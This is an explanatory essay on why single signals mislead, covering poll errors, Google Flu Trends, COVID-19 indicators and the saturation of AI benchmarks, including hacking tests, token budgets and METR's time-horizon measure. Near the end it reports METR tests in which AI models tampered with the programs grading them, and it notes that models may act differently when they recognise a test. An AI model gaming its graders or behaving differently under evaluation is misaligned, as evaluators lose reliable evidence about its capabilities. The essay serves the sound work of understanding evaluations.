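Analysts disagree about why the polls were wrong. Kellner thinks they missed large shifts among young, black and Hispanic voters. Morris thinks pollsters mostly reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. In Morris's own September and October polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15 points, close to the result. These respondents had also voted in 2024 much as the people who turned out had. This is good evidence about Morris's polls but weaker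 evidence about other pollsters' work.

According to Morris, the models that relied most on people's voting history seem to have done worst. If he is right, an assumption that would have improved Selzer's poll in 2024 made many polls worse in 2026. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 already used weighting by party or past vote, which many pollsters had adopted to avoid underestimating Trump again. Before the midterms, Nuttycombe and Foley warned in *Total Recall Bias* that some of Trump's 2024 voters no longer said they had voted for him, so matching a sample to the 2024 result would include too many of those who still did. They estimated that this would understate Democrats by about two points.

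Readers who adjusted the polls for past errors could have ended up further off than the polls were. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article that says many Democrats remembered the earlier misses and expected another disappointment. Someone who subtracted the three-point error of 2016 from a nine-point lead would have predicted a six-point lead and been wrong by seven points instead of four.

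### Herding and discarded outliers

Polls can also share errors through *herding*, when pollsters adjust their results towards each other. A pollster with an unusual result might change the weighting until the result looks normal, or not publish it. This can make sense for the firm, since the average is usually more accurate than any one poll. But a poll adjusted to match the average adds little new information, and it makes the consensus look stronger than it is.

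Herding is difficult to prove from outside. Polls of about 800 people should show leads that scatter with a standard deviation of more than 3 points, even if every pollster uses a perfect method. Results much closer together than that are suspicious, but weighting every sample to the same past vote would also bring them closer without copying. In *The tortured pollsters department* (Garcia, 2026), a political reporter argues that fear of another miss made pollsters too cautious in 2026, and that Trump's lawsuit against Selzer added to it. This is a plausible account of their motives, but it doesn't measure how much anyone herded.

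Garcia also made the opposite mistake. The day before the election, the polling firm AtlasIntel had the Democrat Roy Cooper ahead by 15 points in North Carolina's Senate race. Garcia discarded the poll because of the firm's uneven record, and Cooper won by 19.5. AtlasIntel's final national poll, which had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, was also much closer to the result than the average was. Some outlier will come closest in any election, so this doesn't prove that AtlasIntel has the best method, but it shows that discarding every odd-looking result can mean discarding accurate ones.

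An outlying poll deserves extra weight if its errors are less correlated with those of other polls. Kellner notes that AtlasIntel, unlike the mainstream firms, finds its respondents through an online version of random telephone dialling. Suppose that nine polls' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a tenth poll's errors are independent, and all ten have the same standard deviation. The weights that minimise the expected error give the independent poll about 36%, compared with 10% in a simple average. If the nine polls put Democrats ahead by 9 points and the tenth by 14, the weighted estimate is a lead of 10.8 points, rather than the 14 that someone relying on the tenth poll alone would expect.

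In RealClearPolling's *What To Make of the Selzer Poll?*, an election analyst similarly argued that a surprising result from Selzer counted for more than one from some other pollsters because she didn't weight by past vote. He also saw a reason for doubt, since the *New York Times*/Siena polls didn't weight by past vote either and their results were inconsistent with hers. Giving a poll extra weight for its independence improves estimates on average, but it would have made the forecast worse in Iowa in 2024.

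## What does disease surveillance show about relying on one signal?

An election tests a poll only once, but health agencies publish figures on flu and COVID-19 every week, so researchers can compare an indicator with better data for years and see roughly when it became unreliable. Google's estimates of flu activity and the count of confirmed COVID-19 cases both used enormous amounts of data, and both misled people who relied on them alone.

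### How Google Flu Trends worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu through a network of doctors who report what percentage of their patients have flu-like symptoms. That percentage is only an indicator, since flu-like illness doesn't necessarily match flu infections (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011, *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*). The figures also come out one to two weeks late. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated the same percentage from people's searches with a delay of about a day.

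To build their flu model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. They then checked how well each search's share alone matched the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in nine regions over 128 weeks, whether or not the search had anything to do with flu. They ranked the searches by fit and added together different numbers of them from the top of the list. The top 45 combined gave the best match to held-back data.

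If $Q$ is the combined share of those 45 searches and $P$ is the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error and the constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ come from fitting past data. A 1% rise in the odds that a search is about flu therefore goes with a rise of about $\beta_1$% in the odds that a patient has flu-like symptoms. On 42 later weeks that the engineers had not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

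There were some warning signs. Searches about high school basketball were among the top 100, and the fit got sharply worse when the engineers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations". Basketball, the Oscars and flu all have their season in winter, so these matches were as misleading as the bellwether counties' records. The model's 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) were also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they covered only four flu seasons. The final 42-week test added one more ordinary winter.

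### The pandemic that the searches missed

In April 2009, outside the usual winter flu season, a new strain of H1N1 flu reached the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google's estimates of the extra illness in this first wave were 30 to 40 times too low. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

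People had changed what they searched for. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and CDC staff, found that searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had made up 42% of the model's search volume but were unusually low during the pandemic. The search "symptoms of flu" kept following doctor visits closely, but searches for general flu symptoms made up only about 2% of the volume. The model reflected what people search for during a normal winter flu season, which was no longer a good guide when the season and the virus were different.

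A popular measure of accuracy concealed the failure. Olson and colleagues found that Google's national estimates still correlated strongly with the official figures during the first wave. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of how far they move. If the true percentages over five weeks are 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2, and the estimates are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, the correlation is perfect, but the estimates have missed nearly the whole epidemic. In New York City, the estimate really did rise by only about 0.05 points for each point of extra illness. (Cook and colleagues got a national correlation of just 0.29 for the first wave, perhaps because they left out two weeks of intense media coverage.)

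### Two years of overestimates

In September 2009 Google released a revised model with about 160 searches, most of them more directly about flu. It followed the pandemic's second wave well at the national level. But from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 they peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with 6.1% in the CDC's data, and the peak came three weeks late.

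The most common explanation was that alarming news coverage made healthy people search for information about flu. This may have contributed in 2012–13, but it doesn't easily explain errors that lasted two years. The revised model's estimates also stayed accurate during the earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu, although this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Google had fitted the model to data from both periods.

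Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 the company reported that it had started suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". If someone looks up flu and then clicks a suggested search for flu treatments, the number of flu searches goes up without anybody else being ill. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu did rise and fall with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders couldn't test the explanation directly without the full list of searches in the model, which Google never published.

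### Combining searches with late official data

By then, search data alone was a less accurate guide to current flu levels than old official data. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports and the time of year had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate than Google's. But a model that used both sources had an average error of 0.232, about a quarter lower than the projection from official data alone.

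The combination worked because the CDC's data were accurate but late, while Google's were prompt but had errors that persisted from week to week. If the latest CDC report shows that Google's estimate for two weeks ago was 3 points too high, this week's estimate is probably too high as well, so a forecaster can lower it and still use the search data to see whether flu is rising. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up on the 2013–14 season, recounts that Google's engineers had decided not to use earlier CDC reports in this way.

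Defenders of search data had some good replies. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote from the start that the system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance, that panic could inflate its estimates, and that it was most useful as a prompt for further investigation. Cook and colleagues argued that the official figures were distorted too, because people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor when the pandemic began. They concluded that both of Google's models had "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. That is generous to the original model, whose typical error in 2009 was three times its earlier level.

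The defenders of Google Flu Trends have a harder time showing that anyone needed its search data. New York City already had a computer system that counted flu-like illness in emergency departments with a delay of about a day. Olson and colleagues judged it as timely as Google Flu Trends and more accurate. Some of them worked for the city's health department, which ran the system, but the figures for 2009 support their judgment. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, notes that Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

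### Why confirmed cases can fall while infections rise

A confirmed COVID-19 case requires an infected person and a positive test that reaches the authorities. The count therefore depends on how much testing is done, much as an AI model's score depends on how hard its testers try to elicit its capabilities. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates that about 6.5 million Americans had been infected by 18 April 2020, nine times the number of confirmed cases, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 20 times. Incomplete testing accounted for most of the gap.

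An undercount would matter less if it were constant, because the trend would still be right. But testing changes over time. Take a city with these invented figures, and assume that the tests are perfectly accurate:

| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections | 10,000 | 15,000 | up 50% |
| Share of infected people who get tested | 40% | 20% | halved |
| Confirmed cases | 4,000 | 3,000 | down 25% |
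| Uninfected people tested | 36,000 | 12,000 | down 67% |
| Share of tests that are positive | 10% | 20% | doubled |

Cases equal infections multiplied by the share of infected people who get tested. Infections grew by a factor of 1.5 and the share halved, so cases fell to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of their earlier level. Someone who saw only the case count would think the outbreak was shrinking.

The reverse can also happen. In June 2020, President Trump said that American cases were going up because the country was testing so much. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* finds that he may have been partly right, since cases would have fallen that month if testing had stayed level and the share of positive tests had been the same. When he made a similar claim in late July, it was probably wrong, because the share of positive tests was growing along with the number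 of tests.

### Test positivity and hospital admissions

Test positivity, the share of tests that are positive, partly corrects for the amount of testing. In the invented city it moves in the right direction, although it doubles when infections rise by only half. It still depends on who gets tested. As *Better public decisions on COVID-19* explains, people who get tested because they fear they are infected raise the rate, while people who need proof that they are not infected lower it. If 45,000 more people in the city, none of them infected, had been tested for work in week 5, positivity would have fallen to 5% instead of rising to 20%.

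Real data show the same weakness. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* found that in early April 2020, positivity in American states tended to fall when testing rose, a sign that the people tested were not a random sample. Delays can also distort positivity if positive and negative results take different amounts of time to reach the authorities.

Hospital admissions depend less on who decides to get a test. In *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023) evaluated ten indicators for the CDC and recommended admissions as the main one. Admissions agreed well with the other measures and lagged only about four days behind test positivity and emergency department visits. But as with the polls, the indicators could agree and still share an error. Levels based on admissions also matched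 the CDC's previous warning levels more than 99% of the time, but Scobie and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising because admissions largely determined the previous levels.

The meaning of both indicators changed during the pandemic. Ten weekly admissions per 100,000 people corresponded to roughly 5% positivity in one national network of laboratories before April 2022, and to roughly 10% afterwards. Scobie and colleagues attribute this to a decline in testing, but positivity would also rise relative to admissions if infections became less likely to put people in hospital. Vaccines, earlier infections and better treatment probably had this effect, so a given number of admissions came to represent more infections. A threshold for admissions set in 2020 would have needed revising by 2022 even if every hospital had reported perfectly.

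### What wastewater can and can't check

People infected with COVID-19 shed the virus into sewers whether or not they have symptoms or take a test. In *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US*, Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2023) used data from 268 counties from January to September 2022 to test how well the amount of virus in a county's wastewater, relative to past levels there, distinguished counties with high reported case rates from the rest. They measured the probability that a county with a high case rate had a higher wastewater reading than one without, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This probability fell from 0.95 in the first quarter to 0.84 in the second and 0.72 in the third.

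Varkila and colleagues think that case counts were becoming a worse indicator, rather than wastewater, because more people were testing at home. They cite an analysis of nearly 400 million home tests from four manufacturers, in which users reported results for only 3% of the tests. *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024* supports this explanation. In that community, wastewater readings correlated more strongly with self-reported test results than with those from healthcare providers.

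Wastewater monitoring also has faults. Scientists don't know precisely how much virus an infected person sheds, and the amount may vary with immunity and the variant. The choice of statistic matters too. When Varkila and colleagues used the percentage change in virus over 15 days instead of the level, the result was barely better than chance.

Wastewater also doesn't reliably give an early warning. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* found that five years of wastewater samples from Munich correlated with reported cases but didn't consistently lead or lag them from week to week. In the Alaskan study, a peak in January 2024 appeared in wastewater eight days after it appeared in clinical tests. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of Respiratory Viruses in the SARS-CoV-2 Post-Pandemic Period in Mexico* found little correlation between wastewater data and hospital admissions.

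Wastewater is still a useful check on case counts because it has different faults. In the invented city, if shedding per person stayed the same, the amount of virus in wastewater would rise by about 50% while the case count fell by 25%. The health department could infer from the disagreement that at least one indicator was wrong. It could then look at the number of tests, which had dropped from 40,000 to 15,000, and suspect the case count.

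Sometimes there isn't enough other information to tell whether a signal is real. In July 2025, French researchers saw a brief, high peak of SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater with no matching rise in case-based indicators. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* suggests that summer testing was probably too limited to detect a real rise in infections, but it also considers changes in shedding and random noise as possible explanations.

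When the U.S. public health emergency ended in May 2023, the CDC stopped publishing national case counts. *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* lists the replacements, including hospital admissions, deaths, emergency department visits, test positivity and wastewater monitoring.

### Combining forecasts in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Signals can also be forecasts. In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from universities, companies and individuals and combined them into an *ensemble*. From July 2020, the ensemble took the median of the submitted forecasts, so one extreme forecast could hardly affect it.

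Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models, including the ensemble and a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the latest week's level. The models predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Each forecast gave a set of ranges as well as a central estimate. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the result with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

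$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance of the result outside the range})$$

and lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 50% chance of between 100 and 140 deaths, and 170 people die. The score is 40 + 4 × 30 = 160. A range of 80 to 180 would have scored only 100, but it would also have scored 100 if 120 people had died, when the narrower range would have scored 40. The scoring therefore penalises both false confidence and unnecessary vagueness. Cramer and colleagues combined the scores for eleven ranges with the error of the central estimate, and then compared each model with the baseline.

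The ensemble had the lowest error, at 61% of the baseline's. The two best individual models were close behind at 63% and 64%, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those would be. Ten of the 28 models, including the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline. Only the ensemble beat the baseline in every state and territory. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its predictions, although it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model.

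The ensemble did much worse when the trend changed quickly. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Because the models shared this error, taking their median could not remove it. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. Its worst four-week-ahead forecasts were for early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models beat it.

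Case forecasts were even less reliable. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that fewer than half of actual case counts fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped posting these forecasts in December 2021. Deaths are easier to predict because cases and hospital admissions rise first. Cases have no comparably good leading indicator, so most models mainly extended the current trend, and adding data such as people's movements or web searches had brought only modest gains, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

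The model that predicted the last turning point may not be the best one to rely on next. Cramer and colleagues warn that judging forecasts only at turning points can reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, including when none occur. Two models that anticipated a fall in Polish cases in early 2021 deserve more attention because both teams had drawn heavily on what happened after earlier restrictions in Poland, which gives a reason for their success other than luck.

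## What happens when AI models outgrow the tests meant to give warning?

Google's flu estimates became unreliable when people changed what they searched for, as did COVID-19 case counts when fewer infected people got tested. A test of an AI model can become uninformative without any such change, because the models get better. In 2025 and 2026, models scored at or near the maximum on several hacking tests that were meant to warn of danger.

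### Why easy questions carry little information

Exam designers often describe a test-taker's ability as a number $\theta$ and a question's difficulty as a number $b$, and assume that the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

If ability rises by a small amount, $p$ rises by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. Chance also affects the answer, with a variance of $p(1-p)$. The standard measure of how much an answer reveals about ability is the squared effect of ability divided by the variance:

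$$\text{information} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

A question that a model answers correctly half the time provides 0.25 units of information, compared with about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. Measuring the model's ability with the same precision therefore takes about 25 times as many of the easier questions.

Suppose model B has ten times model A's odds of answering any question correctly. On 100 questions that A gets right half the time, A will score about 50 and B about 91, so the difference is obvious. On 100 questions that A gets right 99% of the time, A will average 99 and B 99.9, and about a third of the time both will get full marks.

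A test gives just as little information when $p$ is near zero, so one that is far too hard is no better than one that is far too easy. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the older hacking challenges and none of the newer ones, so its ability is presumably between the difficulty levels of the two sets, but these results don't show where.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They analysed 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Their index compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

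$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

SE is the standard error of the gap, so $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. Saturation counts as high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the top five models score between 94% and 95% on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.91, but it would be almost 0 if all 10,000 questions were counted. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order. Only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories, though most of the rest moved to a neighbouring category. The index also doesn't measure whether the scores are high,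 so some of the 29 may be tests on which the best models all have similarly low scores.

Keeping test data private didn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Expert curation may delay saturation, but it doesn't prevent it. One example was ARC-AGI, a reasoning test that had gone unsaturated for years. Ten models from 2026 share a score of 98.5% on its first version in the results table of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test.

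### Hacking tests at their ceiling

For safety, a test's ability to separate dangerous models from harmless ones matters more than its ability to rank the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a saturated benchmark may still be useful as a coarse filter. But a warning test loses even that use once models without the dangerous capability pass it. In the earlier example of a prerequisite test, a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 2. If models improve until 98% of those with the dangerous capability and 95% of those without it pass, the ratio falls to 1.03. An evaluator who initially thought a model had a 5% chance of having the capability should still put the chance at about 5% after it passes.

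A perfect score on one hacking test can look like a warning that a model has mastered hacking, even if it scores much lower on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, reports a score of 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. The software developer Simon Willison also listed the model's score on another hacking test, ExploitGym, as 42.4%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 30.3% on ExploitGym.

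From now on, anyone who follows only ExploitBench will see a flat line at 100%, which could look like a pause in progress. Something similar happened with MMLU, a general knowledge exam. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, but had only reached 90.2% by 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Models kept improving, though, and the best score on a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Lee also thought that METR's suite of software tasks was close to saturation by then.

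David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of additional training and human experts. By late 2025, Armadin considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater nevertheless thought testers were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI-based attack testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks.

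The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has less of a stake in the results, and it ran into the same limit. It has a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. It uses the results to calculate a model's *time horizon*, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI could tell from the suite that these models were better than earlier ones, but it couldn't put a reliable upper limit on their abilities.

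AISI also has two larger exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network. Mythos Preview completed one, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A better model could still score much higher on both. But the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so even succeeding in all ten attempts wouldn't show that it could break into a well-protected company.

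### What biology questions measure

The gap between test scores and actual danger is probably wider in biology, because much of the work is physical. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers them a choice of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't recall the answer can recognize it in the list. Random guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options each will score about 70%.

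Tests that look more practical have a similar problem. In one kind, a model looks for errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols. Batalis, a biochemist, points out that finding these errors isn't direct evidence that the model can help someone work out why an experiment failed. The planted errors are in the text, but a real experiment can fail even when the protocol is fine, because of a contaminated sample or a clumsy movement that the user never mentions.

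Batalis concludes that people should ask what each test measured, not that the tests are bad. Once a model gets a perfect quiz score, its developer can no longer reassure people that it lacks the necessary knowledge. The developer then needs evidence about the later steps, for example from uplift trials.

### Token budgets

Low scores can also mislead if testers stop a model before it has finished. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a test usually limits how many a model can use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits to between 10 and 1,000 times their usual level. They gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing results from two hacking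 tests. Scores rose substantially on several of the tests, and newer models generally did better than older ones when the limits were high.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so the budget affects both how capable models look and how fast they appear to be improving.

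I would read the 14-hour estimate as "much more than 2". AISI's earlier post put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted.

A token limit distorts results most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows with the time a human would need, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. A model that could finish a long task but runs out of tokens scores zero, the same as a model that can't do the task at all. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

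There may be no natural point at which to stop raising a test's token budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on AISI's two simulated networks, found no plateau within the budgets it covered. In its work on hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (4.3 doublings) adds about 22 points but costs up to 20 times as much. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that large security tests are becoming too expensive, and that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. These testers will be tempted to use small budgets, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

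The largest possible token budget isn't right for every purpose either. McFadyen and colleagues note that high budgets help assess what well-funded attackers could do, while low ones are more relevant to people with few resources. In half of their main runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct and let it submit up to 999 times. This is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can often see at once whether something has worked, but someone growing a virus might wait days to find out. Tokens beyond the usual budget made little difference on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. Token limits may therefore distort biology results less than hacking results, but neither study tested laboratory biology.

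AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress. Without a limit, success rates on its hacking suite were so high that it couldn't calculate time horizons. The limit makes the models fail often enough for AISI to compare them, but the results understate what they can do.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two set-ups

Testers also decide what a model can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from ARC Prize, consists of puzzle games without instructions. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it shows unusually clearly how much the set-up matters.

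OpenAI was surprised when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history got too long. The model had to work out the game again on each turn, with only a record of recent moves and its own brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old history with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

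ARC Prize now tests models both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the results for that model, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes those for its successor.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

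People who compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% were comparing scores from two different set-ups. ARC Prize's results table makes this mistake easy, because it has one score per model and no column for the set-up. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, which is the software around a model. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's own runs and still got only 38.3%, though on different games. Scores in the standard set-up also rose sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

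The adapted set-up is the better guide to what a model could do for an attacker, since OpenAI uses the same memory settings in its products. GPT-6 Astra's best result also cost less there, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard set-up. But the adapted test is saturated, so GPT-6.2 Astra could gain only 0.1 points over its predecessor, compared with 7.6 points in the standard set-up. ARC Prize's standard software and AISI's token limit both keep a test informative by limiting what the models can do, so the resulting scores are useful for measuring progress but are weak evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

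### Contamination and Goodhart's law

A model can also do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. *Contamination* means the model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. Suppose 30% of a test has leaked, and a model gets all the leaked questions right and half of the rest. It will score 65% instead of 50%, and the extra 15 points don't measure how well it would handle a new problem.

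To reduce this risk, ARC Prize only reports record scores on tasks it doesn't publish, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This is worth doing even if Akhtar and colleagues are right that privacy doesn't prevent saturation, because it helps keep scores trustworthy. Models can still outgrow a private test by getting better at the task.

Contamination and faulty questions can push scores on the same test in opposite directions. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, after an audit found faulty checks in 59.4% of the problems it examined. According to Akhtar and colleagues, some checks rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse. Scores also increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code during training, which made some models look better. Akhtar and colleagues mention the faulty checks in connection with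 problems that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark may be lower.

Even without a leak, training towards a published test can make its scores less meaningful. This follows from *Goodhart's law*, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Armadin's four weeks of work may have had this effect. If the additional training taught its agents patterns specific to public benchmarks, they could have beaten every one of them without becoming equally good at attacking real companies. Axios doesn't describe the training in enough detail to tell.

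A model can also learn to satisfy the grading software instead of doing the task. R&D World describes 2025 tests by METR in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with the programs that graded them. On certain AI research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, this happened in every attempt. Models may also recognise that they are taking a test and behave differently.

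Developers have reasons to push scores on dangerous-capability evaluations up or down. Skill at finding security flaws is useful to paying customers who want to fix them, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. A high score on a quiz about biological weapons has little commercial value and may oblige the developer to add costly safeguards. Training a model to refuse the questions would lower its score, but anyone who got around the refusals could still use the knowledge. METR's template guards against this by having testers try to retrain the model.

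## What does the time-horizon graph measure, and what has been read into it?

AISI's time horizon for hacking is a variant of a measure METR introduced in March 2025. METR plots the length of the tasks each AI model can complete against the model's release date, and the line rises steeply. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes the tech world as sometimes "hanging on the latest update to one graph".

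METR's original claims were more modest than what has since been read into the graph. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. But models couldn't yet reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and METR said it was unclear how the measure related to real-world effects.

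### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

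A model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff also check for cheating and for attempts that needed more tokens than they were allowed.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the model's estimated chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

This is the exam designers' formula with $\ln h$ as ability and $\ln t$ as difficulty, plus a number $\beta$ for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon, which is the headline figure. Rearranging the formula gives $p/(1-p) = (h/t)^\beta$, and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

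$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the bracket is 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81:

$$137 \text{ minutes} \times 0.25^{1/0.81} \approx 25 \text{ minutes}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an even shallower curve. METR puts its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, a tenth as long.

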